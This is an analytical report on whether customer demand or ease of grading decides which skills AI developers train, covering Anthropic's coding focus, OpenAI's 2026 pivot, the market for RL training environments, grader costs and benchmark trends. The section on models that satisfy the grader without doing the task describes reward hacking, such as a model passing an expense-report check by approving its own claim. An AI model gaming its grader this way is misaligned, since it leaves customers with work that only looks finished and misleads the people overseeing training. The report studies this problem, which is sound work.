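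Some of their evidence suggests that demand is hard to predict, which makes it a poor guide for developers. ChatGPT and Claude Code apparently surprised the companies that made them. OpenAI's video app Sora was an immediate hit but cost more to run than it could earn. The investor documents they cite projected that businesses would provide around 40% of OpenAI's revenue by 2030, but within months of the report businesses were already providing more than half. If developers misjudge their markets this badly, they may have to release products to find out what sells, and by then most of the training will be over.

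The report's main concern is whether customers will pay for safety. Businesses buy cautiously because they worry about regulators and lawsuits. But a company choosing between AI products can make little use of the technical documents developers publish about their models, and may end up with a riskier system than it wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts a similar problem wherever a buyer can't observe what it cares about.

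Individual consumers may worry about their own data but much less about harm to others. Governments have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to demand safe systems, but they may also press developers to remove restrictions for military or police work. Models that a company builds only for itself get the least outside scrutiny. A shift of revenue from consumers to businesses could thus strengthen the incentives to make models reliable and better at code.

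### Why Anthropic concentrated on code

In a podcast interview quoted by MBI Deep Dives (probably The MAD Podcast's *Sonnet 4.5 & the AI Plateau Myth*, 2025), Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas gave two reasons for the company's focus on coding. First, coding models would help Anthropic with its own AI research, and he expects the speed of progress to depend on how much AI can help with such work. Second, coding would bring in income, which Anthropic needs to do the research it considers important. He described coding as a huge market of customers who are keen to try new tools.

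He then attributed models' early skill at coding to plentiful data and automatic tests. Unlike a self-driving car, which has to work the first time, a coding model can fail a hundred times as long as it succeeds once.

Douglas therefore gave all the reasons that make coding a difficult case. He called coding the "nearest-term tractable" area with economic impact, which combines demand and ease much as Acemoglu's model does. He said Anthropic wants revenue chiefly to pay for research.

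The first reason has some support outside the interview. According to Zvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Neither number measures research progress, and both come from a company that was about to sell shares. But they suggest that Anthropic's own staff would want better coding models even if no customer did.

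Anthropic also has less freedom to ignore revenue than it once did. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, so the law does not require it to pursue profit alone. But it has made about $900 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic could cancel some of the contracts but must pay for others whether or not it uses the computing power. A developer with bills of this size has a strong reason to favour skills that sell, whatever its original reason for wanting to earn money.

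### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI is a more useful case because its priorities changed within a few months. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders planned to refocus the company on coding and business users. According to Arámburo's summary, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026), Fidji Simo, the head of applications, had told staff that senior executives were deciding which areas to give less priority. OpenAI declined to comment, but Peers noted in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that The Information had also reported Simo's remarks.

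OpenAI's actions soon confirmed the reports. On 24 March it announced that it would close Sora, leave video generation out of ChatGPT, and limit its shopping features to helping people browse products, without handling purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). It also put a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT on hold indefinitely. It still pursued consumer business, however, and continued to test advertising in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT.

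Simo gave staff a commercial reason. She called Anthropic's growing popularity a "wake-up call", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, and said scattered projects were slowing OpenAI down and lowering the quality of its work. She told them at the same meeting that the company had to "nail" productivity, especially for businesses, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools*.

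This episode comes closer than most to separating demand from ease of training. Code had been easy to check for years, so ease alone can't explain why OpenAI gave it higher priority in early 2026. The change was that a competitor was now visibly earning a great deal from it. The revenue that influenced OpenAI was largely Anthropic's, so comparing a company's own sales with its own priorities could miss the effect of demand altogether.

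There are other possible reasons for the timing. Models had recently become much better at long coding tasks, which made further work on coding more attractive to researchers as well as sales staff. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and investors tend to like a simple plan. Sora was losing money, so OpenAI might have closed it regardless of its views on coding.

In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, a product that carries out long tasks and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Exame reports that OpenAI emphasised gains in programming and multi-step work at the release. Brockman credits these products with the recovery in business sales. But the company had also cut its prices sharply, which would have brought in customers even without a better model.

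The July release came less than four months after Simo's remarks. OpenAI could have changed some post-training in that time, but it may well have settled much of the model's training before those remarks. Its work on coding began before the March announcement, since it had released a desktop application for Codex, its coding product, in February. The reports describe changes in products, and outsiders don't know how far the mix of training tasks changed with them.

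### Whether the skill or the revenue came first

Coding revenue could be large because models are good at coding, rather than the other way round. A period when customers spent heavily on coding models that were still poor at it would support the view that demand caused the improvement, but Anthropic's history has no obvious period like that.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Anthropic's run rate is $87 million |
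| September 2024 | Boris Cherny, who will create Claude Code, joins Anthropic |
| December 2024 | Run rate reaches $1 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Code goes on public sale |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 marks a large step in coding ability |
| End of 2025 | Run rate is $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Run rate is $14 billion, with over $2.5 billion from Claude Code |
| April 2026 | Run rate is $30 billion |
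| May 2026 | Run rate passes $47 billion |

The run rates come from Futurum Group. Nearly all of this revenue came after the investment in coding began. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on training for coding tasks with attracting its business customers. MBI Deep Dives, writing in 2026, dates that focus to the last couple of years, so it would have begun when Anthropic earned very little compared with today.

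Claude Code seems to have begun without a commercial plan. The journalist Casey Newton, who interviewed Cherny, understood that nobody had told Cherny to build a coding product. After a couple of months' work, Cherny released a version inside the company, and a fifth of Anthropic's engineers started using it on the first day. Claude Code reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion within six months of its public launch.

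The largest revenue growth followed a jump in capability. Willison (2026), writing in January, thought that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed a threshold that let them solve much harder coding problems. This is one programmer's impression, but Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026. Koren and colleagues' model predicts abrupt growth of this kind. Revenue from spring 2026 can't have paid for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the previous November.

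This rules out only a narrow form of the demand-led explanation, in which a company waits for sales before training its models. A company can also train for sales it expects. Douglas pointed to the demand for software, which existed long before language models and which earlier improvements in programming tools had never satisfied. If Anthropic invested because it foresaw this revenue, demand still led to the investment, even though the revenue came later.

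Not every developer had such expectations. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had no plans to make revenue and no idea how it might. He suggested that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn a return for investors. CNAS cites the remark to show how recently AI companies began to feel commercial pressure. At least at that time, customers had little influence on what OpenAI chose to improve.

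By 2026, better coding models brought in revenue, which paid for the computing and staff that made the next models better. Revenue and progress would therefore rise together even if developers had first chosen code purely because it was easy to train. To measure how much revenue contributes to progress, researchers would need a change in sales unrelated to model quality. They might be able to use the loss of one of Anthropic's five largest customers for such an unrelated reason, if people outside the company could see whether its training priorities then changed.

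### What a stated reason is worth

A developer's explanation is most informative when it comes before the result, because people who have succeeded at something tend to remember their reasons as clearer than they were. Douglas spoke in 2025, after Anthropic had succeeded with code, and Brockman in November 2026, after OpenAI's sales had recovered. Simo spoke to staff before anyone knew whether the change would work, and OpenAI gave up a well-known product when it closed Sora. Her remarks are therefore better evidence of what the company was aiming at, although they reached the public through reporters.

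What a developer says it aims at may also depend on its audience. Investors like to hear about large markets, while researchers whom a company hopes to hire may prefer to hear about scientific progress. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, but its purpose is still to sell shares. Anthropic gives AI research a central place both in its prospectus and in Douglas's interview, which makes it more likely that the company is sincere about this aim.

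Even if a developer explains its choices sincerely, its explanation doesn't show what it would have done without customer demand. Douglas gave several reasons for working on code, and any one of them might have been enough. If customers had not wanted coding models, Anthropic might still have built them for its own researchers, although with far less money to spend on training.

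## What developers buy and build to train on

Developers buy RL environments and accompanying tasks from suppliers. These purchases are the most direct public evidence of what developers want their models to get better at, since spending money commits a company more than giving an interview does. The evidence is incomplete because the contracts are private and developers also build many environments themselves.

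### The market for training tasks

More than 35 companies had started selling RL environments by January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. They compete with larger firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. A typical product is a working copy of a spreadsheet program, a holiday-rental site or a financial data terminal, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that customers want environments for RL perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

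Mathematics and coding came first. OpenAI trained o1, the model that started the current wave of RL, on problems from both fields because a computer could check the answers. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said coding was still a major source of demand, but much of the growth was now in enterprise workflows, which are office tasks such as updating customer records, making slides from a brief or building a table in a spreadsheet. One interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking".

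The reported shift from mathematics to office work suggests that customer demand influences what developers buy. Ease of training alone would have favoured mathematics, whose tasks are cheap to produce and often need no simulated software. But mathematics tasks also seem to transfer less well to other skills, which would make them a poor purchase whatever customers wanted, and the evidence for the shift is one person's impression rather than sales figures. The order of purchases is consistent with developers starting with the tasks that were easiest to check and then moving towards those businesses would pay for.

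The large developers buy in different ways, though Kourabi and Patel present much of this as belief, not established fact. Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new supplier's first customer. Coding is still central to its purchases, but the company is increasingly buying for computer use and biology. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers and spends more on data overall. At Google, researchers on separate teams do the buying, and they have mostly wanted coding and computer-use environments, especially for machine-learning tasks. Those purchases seem to reflect internal demand, since the people choosing the tasks build models themselves.

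Customer demand and ease of checking do not explain all spending well. Kourabi and Patel report growing purchases in photography, music and design, where quality is a matter of taste and businesses spend much less than they do on code. They attribute this to developers wanting breadth as well as depth.

Purchases don't show all of a developer's training priorities, because developers also write some tasks themselves. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" of this work. Writing tasks in-house saves the supplier's margin, keeps training priorities secret and uses the developer's own expertise, for instance in AI research. Barber and Denain do not mention cyber tasks among the domains on sale, but a developer that trains on such tasks has good reasons to write them itself. Purchases are therefore a better guide to office skills than to the skills that matter most for safety.

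### What a task costs

Prices vary widely with how realistic the simulation is. The figure for copied websites comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the others come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
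| A contract with one supplier | From $300,000 to over $1 million a quarter |

OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for the user. At the usual price, 300 replicas would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them to train later models.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. When a supplier sells the same tasks to several developers, their models train on the same things, which should make their strengths more alike. A developer that pays for exclusivity is therefore paying to get ahead of its rivals as well as to improve its own model.

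Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. That would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, which cites the prospectus, though this includes the cost of running its models for customers.

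The smaller budget for tasks, however, helps determine how developers use the larger one for computing, because they train on the tasks they choose. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing per task during RL. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 therefore makes up 8% to 45% of the combined cost. If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at these prices, it would get 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of computing. Mechanize has an interest in this estimate, which makes expensive tasks look like a sensible way to avoid wasting computing power.

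Figures from the second half of 2026 come mostly from suppliers. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and other experts to produce training material and judge models' answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from foundation model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Information reported these numbers from a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Model developers therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months for training data and evaluation of all kinds. Mercor passes on roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts, so most of the money pays for human judgement.

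Mercor's chief executive said in July that its run rate was $2 billion, double what it had been four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The whole market has probably grown more slowly, because some of the business going to firms like Mercor must have come from Scale AI. Scale AI was once the leading supplier, with revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped buying from it after Meta absorbed much of the company.

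Investors are betting that developers will buy more simulated work. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment maker that Mercor's chief executive had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*). Bespoke Labs, another environment maker, raised $40 million from backers including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

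Plato, a start-up that raised $16 million in October, gives the clearest sign of which skills these investors expect to sell. It pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, including jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). In the same month, the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on data from businesses to build similar environments. Funding rounds and announced plans show what people expect developers to want, which may differ from what developers buy.

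### Three tasks and their graders

The founder said that enterprise workflows would "explode" because developers look for what is valuable and quantifiable. Taken strictly, this means that a skill nobody can grade stays out of training, however much customers want it. It could also be read more loosely, to mean that customer demand leads developers to spend money on better graders, so that valuable skills become quantifiable over time. How much this spending helps depends on the task.

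*A bug fix* is the easiest case, because someone has usually already written the tests that can grade it. Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, gathers such tests automatically. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public projects, and a program keeps those that solved a well-described problem, were accepted by the project, and added or changed tests. A language model then works out how to install each project. The system runs the tests with and without the change and keeps only the tasks where the results confirm the repair.

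This leaves 21,336 tasks, or just under 5%. The low yield hardly matters because the raw material is free and the checking is automatic. Developers can also take working code and have a model insert new bugs. Private code is worth more because rivals can't train on it, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to make environments from their code.

*An expense report* comes with no such tests. The supplier has to build a copy of the expenses program and fill it with invented employees, receipts and company rules. It then writes a request, such as claiming the costs of a three-day trip, and works out the correct claim. When the model submits its claim, the grader compares the amounts, dates and categories with those in the correct claim. This catches a wrong total, but it misses a model that got the right total into the system by approving its own claim.

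To catch that, the grader has to examine the steps as well as the result. Plato says it does this and checks whether the model followed the rules. All this costs more than reusing old tests, but one copied program can support hundreds of tasks. A developer can therefore buy a decent grader for an expense report, if the supplier is careful. A researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers hastily generate copies of websites with AI, and that the copies have too many errors to be useful.

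*An engineering design judgement* is much harder to grade. Suppose a company wants its invoicing program to handle a second currency. One design converts every amount when it arrives, and another stores the original amount and converts it later. Both pass the tests, but which is better depends on how the company will want to change the program over the next few years. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, but some make better design trade-offs.

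The developer could ask experienced engineers to compare the designs. Experts grading GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, took over an hour for each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). As a rough estimate, if the model attempts a task 64 times and an expert spends an hour on each attempt at an assumed $100 an hour, grading costs $6,400. That is more than three times the top of the usual price range for a task. The developer also has to pay for grading again each time the model returns to the task, whereas rerunning the tests for a bug fix costs almost nothing.

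A grading model is cheaper than expert graders. The one OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' agreement with one another. But the model in training learns to produce whatever the grading model scores highly. Paying more engineers for their opinions can average out individual taste, but a developer can't buy the several years of maintenance that would show which design was right. Biology has a similar limit. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a single experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars.

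The looser reading of the founder's rule therefore holds for expense reports but only partly for design. When a task has a definite correct result, customer demand can overcome the difficulty of building a place to test it, but a larger budget helps less when experts disagree about what is correct.

### Models that satisfy the grader without doing the task

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task. An undeserved pass does more damage in RL than in ordinary marking, because a trick that the model stumbled on once can become its usual method.

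A small error rate in the grader can do a lot of harm on difficult tasks. Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model really does the task, and let $f$ be the share of failed attempts that the grader passes by mistake. If the grader also passes every real success, the share of rewarded attempts that did not deserve it is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose $f$ is 5%. When the model succeeds half the time, about 5% of rewards are undeserved. When it succeeds only 5% of the time, that share rises to 49%. Undeserved rewards mostly slow learning if they are scattered at random, but if they all come from one trick, the model learns the trick.

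As their models improve, developers need harder tasks, and therefore more accurate graders. Suppliers find both difficult to produce. One founder said that checking a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations", and another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was limiting the company's revenue. Developers therefore can't get ten times as many tasks just by spending more money. According to Barber and Denain, models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it was still among buyers' main concerns.

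Reward hacking affects office work and coding differently. In coding tasks, a developer can stop the model from looking up the answer by hiding later versions of the code. More can go wrong in an office simulation, because real companies have many unwritten rules and a grader can only check the ones its designer thought of. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that unmeasured work will be neglected in this situation. Customers who badly want reliable office work may still get models that are good at producing documents that look finished.

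### How OpenAI chose its test of office work

Like Cursor's internal test, GDPval gives a developer's staff a score to improve. Its design is unusual because it selects occupations by their economic size. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important or frequent tasks. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

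Total wages depend on both pay and the number of workers, so a million people earning $60,000 count as much as half a million earning $120,000. The measure therefore roughly reflects both the price effect and the market-size effect in Acemoglu's theory, although what employers pay people may differ from what they would pay for a model.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each takes a person about seven hours on average. OpenAI did not require that a computer be able to grade the results, and it used expert graders for its main scores. Expert grading is affordable for a test that a developer runs now and then, but training requires scores for far more attempts.

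OpenAI picked GDPval's occupations by their value, but within them it picked tasks that a model could attempt on its own. GDPval leaves out work that requires proprietary software, personal information or conversations with colleagues. Each task also comes with full instructions, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs, workers often have to put effort into finding out what needs doing.

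Some of OpenAI's researchers were measuring professional work before the company changed course. GDPval appeared in October 2025, five months before Fidji Simo told staff to concentrate on productivity and business users. The researchers' stated aim was to assess the economic effects of AI, and publishing a test doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models to do well on it. But Kourabi and Patel regard GDPval as the best example of a wider move from testing abstract knowledge to testing usefulness, and they attribute models' better spreadsheets and slides directly to additional RL.

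### Programming's share of public benchmarks

Most public tests look quite different from GDPval. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and had a language model match each task to fields of work and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. People who checked a sample of these matches agreed with about nine in ten. The researchers could then compare the benchmarks with employment and total wages across the economy.

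Wang and colleagues found that the benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, and mainly about programming. Computing and mathematics jobs employ 7.6% of American workers. Management is more lucrative, and they estimate that 88% of its work is digital, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of the examples, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. The skills tested are also unevenly distributed. A great many tasks involve finding information and using computers, but very few involve dealing with other people.

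This result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released touch 48% of the fields of work in the database. SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug fixing, touches 13%, even though it has more than ten times as many tasks.

If demand means the total wages employers pay for each kind of work, these findings count against the demand-led explanation. The neglected fields are large and well paid, and their work is mostly done on computers. Wang and colleagues give a reason very close to the feasibility-led explanation. They blame "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

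But wages are an imperfect measure of demand for AI. Businesses spend more on AI for coding than for any other purpose, so if demand is measured by that spending, the demand-led explanation predicts that AI developers will concentrate on programming. Part of a manager's salary also pays for taking responsibility, which a company can't hand over to a model. And programming is useful in other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the effort that appears to go to software engineers may benefit accountants too. AI spending is also an imperfect measure of demand, because customers buy what already works, and AI worked for coding before it worked for other uses.

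University researchers built many of the benchmarks. They have no customers and little money for expert graders, so they tend to use free, familiar material, often public code. Wang and colleagues treat benchmarks as a main driver of agent development, and developers do compete on the best-known ones. But the growth of enterprise workflows in the environment market suggests that developers' private tasks are a very different mix.

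The study therefore weakens a simple version of the demand-led explanation, in which developers give the most attention to the most valuable work in the economy. It is still consistent with a narrower version, in which developers follow what customers already spend on AI, or soon will. Current spending on simulated offices will help to test this narrower version. If demand is enough, models' office skills should start to catch up with their coding skills. If graders are the real limit, models should improve quickly at expense reports and slowly at the judgements that managers and lawyers make.

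## Whether the skills that pay improve faster

Test results only partly fit the idea that demand decides which skills improve first. If it does, coding should be well ahead, office work should be gaining on it, and mathematics, which has few buyers, should be slowing down. But mathematics has improved at least as fast as coding, and cyber skill has roughly kept up with both.

### Measuring progress by the length of a task

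A score of 60% can mean very different things on two tests, because one test may simply be easier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts tests on a common scale by using the time each task takes a skilled person. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and its chance of success on any task is roughly

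$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. At that value, a model with a horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

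METR applied this method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores up to about spring 2025. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for contest mathematics was among the fastest growing, doubling about every three months, compared with about every four for METR's software tasks.

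Horizons for computer use (operating websites and ordinary programs) were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind but not obviously improving more slowly. Progress was slowest in the self-driving software that Tesla sells to car owners, where METR found that horizons doubled about every 20 months.

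Customer demand doesn't explain this order well. Contest mathematics improved early though it has few buyers, while driving has lagged though many people would pay for a car that drives itself. Driving is an unusual case because, as Douglas noted, a car has to work the first time. Tesla's software also isn't a language model. Still, the slow progress in driving shows that a large market doesn't make a skill easy to train.

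METR also looked at SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from freelance programming jobs with known prices. OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly better or worse at the expensive jobs, which surprised METR. Expensive jobs are presumably harder on average as well as more valuable, so the result is weak evidence about demand. Still, it suggests that a job's price is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it.

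METR's data end before OpenAI turned towards business customers in 2026, so they can't show whether that change altered the rates of improvement. METR's more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports similar exponential trends outside software. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Why the slopes are hard to compare

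Test scores have a ceiling, so equal progress can produce very different gains in score. *Technical Performance*, part of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, reports that scores on the computer-use test OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%. On the S-shaped curve in METR's formula, that is about as much progress as a rise from 90% to 99% on a mathematics test, provided that both tests have the same slope, even though the OSWorld gain looks far more impressive.

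Small analysis decisions also start to matter near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in its statistical model. Correcting it lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

When models approach the top score on a test, testers add harder tasks or repair old ones, so the early and late scores no longer come from the same test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of long software tasks from 14 to 31. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics, according to Epoch AI (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by the software company Vellum. Between those two scores, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected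 version of the test. The corrections can hardly account for most of the 84-point rise, but because of them the two scores can't give a precise rate of improvement.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use in each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks on computer networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on these attacks and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing used, without levelling off, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of completed steps. If testers in one domain allow ten times as much computing as testers in another, part of the apparent difference in skill comes from the extra computing.

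The choice of domains is also biased. METR notes that nearly all benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. People may also build tests for skills they already expect to improve or have begun to worry about. Like the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, the ones METR used barely cover the work of managers or nurses. Similar rates of progress among tested domains are therefore weak evidence about progress in domains that nobody has found a cheap way to test.

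### Progress in five domains

The entries for demand in this table are rough judgements.

| Domain | Commercial demand | Ease of checking | Measured progress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Very high, the largest business use | High where good tests exist | Time horizon doubled about every 4 months from 2024 to early 2025 | METR |
| Competition and research mathematics | Low | High for definite answers, lower for new proofs in ordinary prose | Contest horizon doubled about every 3 months to early 2025; Claude models went from 4% to 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier from November 2025 to September 2026 | METR, Epoch AI, Vellum |
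| Computer use and office work | High and growing | High for a correct form or total, low for judgement | From about 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld, as reported in 2026 | Stanford HAI |
| Creative writing | Modest, mostly from consumers | Low, largely a matter of taste | No absolute rate; voters' ratings from 2024 to 2026 only rank models against one another | Raman and colleagues |
| Cyber | Growing, from companies and governments | High for a working attack | AISI's estimates of the doubling time fell from 8 months (November 2025) to 4.7 (February 2026), and later models beat both | AISI |

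The explanations would differ most over creative writing, where the evidence is poorest. Ratings based on people's preferences can show that one model writes better than another, but they hardly move if every model improves at the same speed. Progress is also hard to measure in any skill that lacks a cheap and stable grader, which makes the feasibility-led explanation awkward to test.

### Mathematics improved without many buyers

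Mathematics has improved at least as fast as coding, even though only coding has many paying customers. Work in the two fields is about equally easy to check, so if demand made skills improve faster, coding should have improved faster than mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, appeared. The three were an index of general capability, METR's software horizon and an index of mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI points out that developers had explicitly targeted programming and mathematics, and that both are easy to check automatically. It warns that harder-to-check skills may not have sped up in the same way.

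Developers still had reasons to want models that were good at mathematics. It was a convenient subject for learning how to train reasoning, and better reasoning might help with code, which customers do pay for. Solving a famous problem is also good publicity, and researchers enjoy it, which is one of the motives Acemoglu lists. But if "demand" covers everything a developer might want, the demand-led explanation can no longer be wrong. The explanation is useful only if "demand" means demand from customers, and mathematics had few customers.

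AI seems to have become good at mathematics before mathematicians began using it widely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians are a small market compared with software companies, so revenue from this growth is unlikely to have funded much training.

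Purchases of training tasks don't match the gains well either. The large gains on FrontierMath's hardest tier came while the market for mathematics tasks was reportedly shrinking. Developers may have written their own tasks or used proof-checking software to generate feedback instead of buying tasks. Mathematical skill may also have improved through training aimed at something else.

### Computer use and office work started late

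Computer use has many potential buyers but was hard to train. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, while people scored about 73%. A typical task took people under two minutes. Models that could solve hard contest problems still failed at simple tasks such as changing a setting.

Demand for this kind of work always existed, so something else must explain the delay. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That is a fairly narrow technical obstacle, though METR notes that it might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying code.

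The best score has since come within six points of human performance. Developers meanwhile bought hundreds of website replicas for training. But before most of that spending, METR had already found computer use improving about as fast as coding. At that rate, it would have caught up with human performance on two-minute tasks anyway. Customer demand may have sustained the rate of improvement, but the scores don't show that it increased the rate.

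Whole office projects are a harder test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out projects lasting several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Most of the improvement was in analysis, and presentation got worse.

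This result doesn't quite fit the simple prediction that skills that are hard to check will lag. Analysis improved even though it is harder to grade than an expense claim, and presentation got worse even though customers notice it at once. A single pair of models can't settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to treat office work as one skill that rises or falls with sales.

Stanford HAI also reports that models score 60% to 90% in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. These fields pay well, and the models are useful in them. But each score was measured at a single point in time, so the scores can't show whether high pay led to faster progress.

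### One general factor, with an exception for Claude

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's analysis notes swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The difference would probably be larger if training on code improved only coding.

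Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the pattern behind this. It uses principal component analysis, a method that combines all the scores into a few weighted sums, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The result can be written roughly as

$$x_{mb} \approx w_b\,G_m + v_b\,S_m,$$

where $x_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ after adjusting for the average, $G_m$ is the model's general capability and $S_m$ is its position on a second scale. The weights $w_b$ and $v_b$ show how strongly each benchmark depends on the two scales.

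General capability accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. The main benchmarks all have similar positive weights on it, from 0.19 to 0.30, whether they test science, code or mathematics. Epoch AI gives no percentage for the other scale, which is barely larger than one would expect from random data. The rest of the variation is spread over components too small to distinguish from noise.

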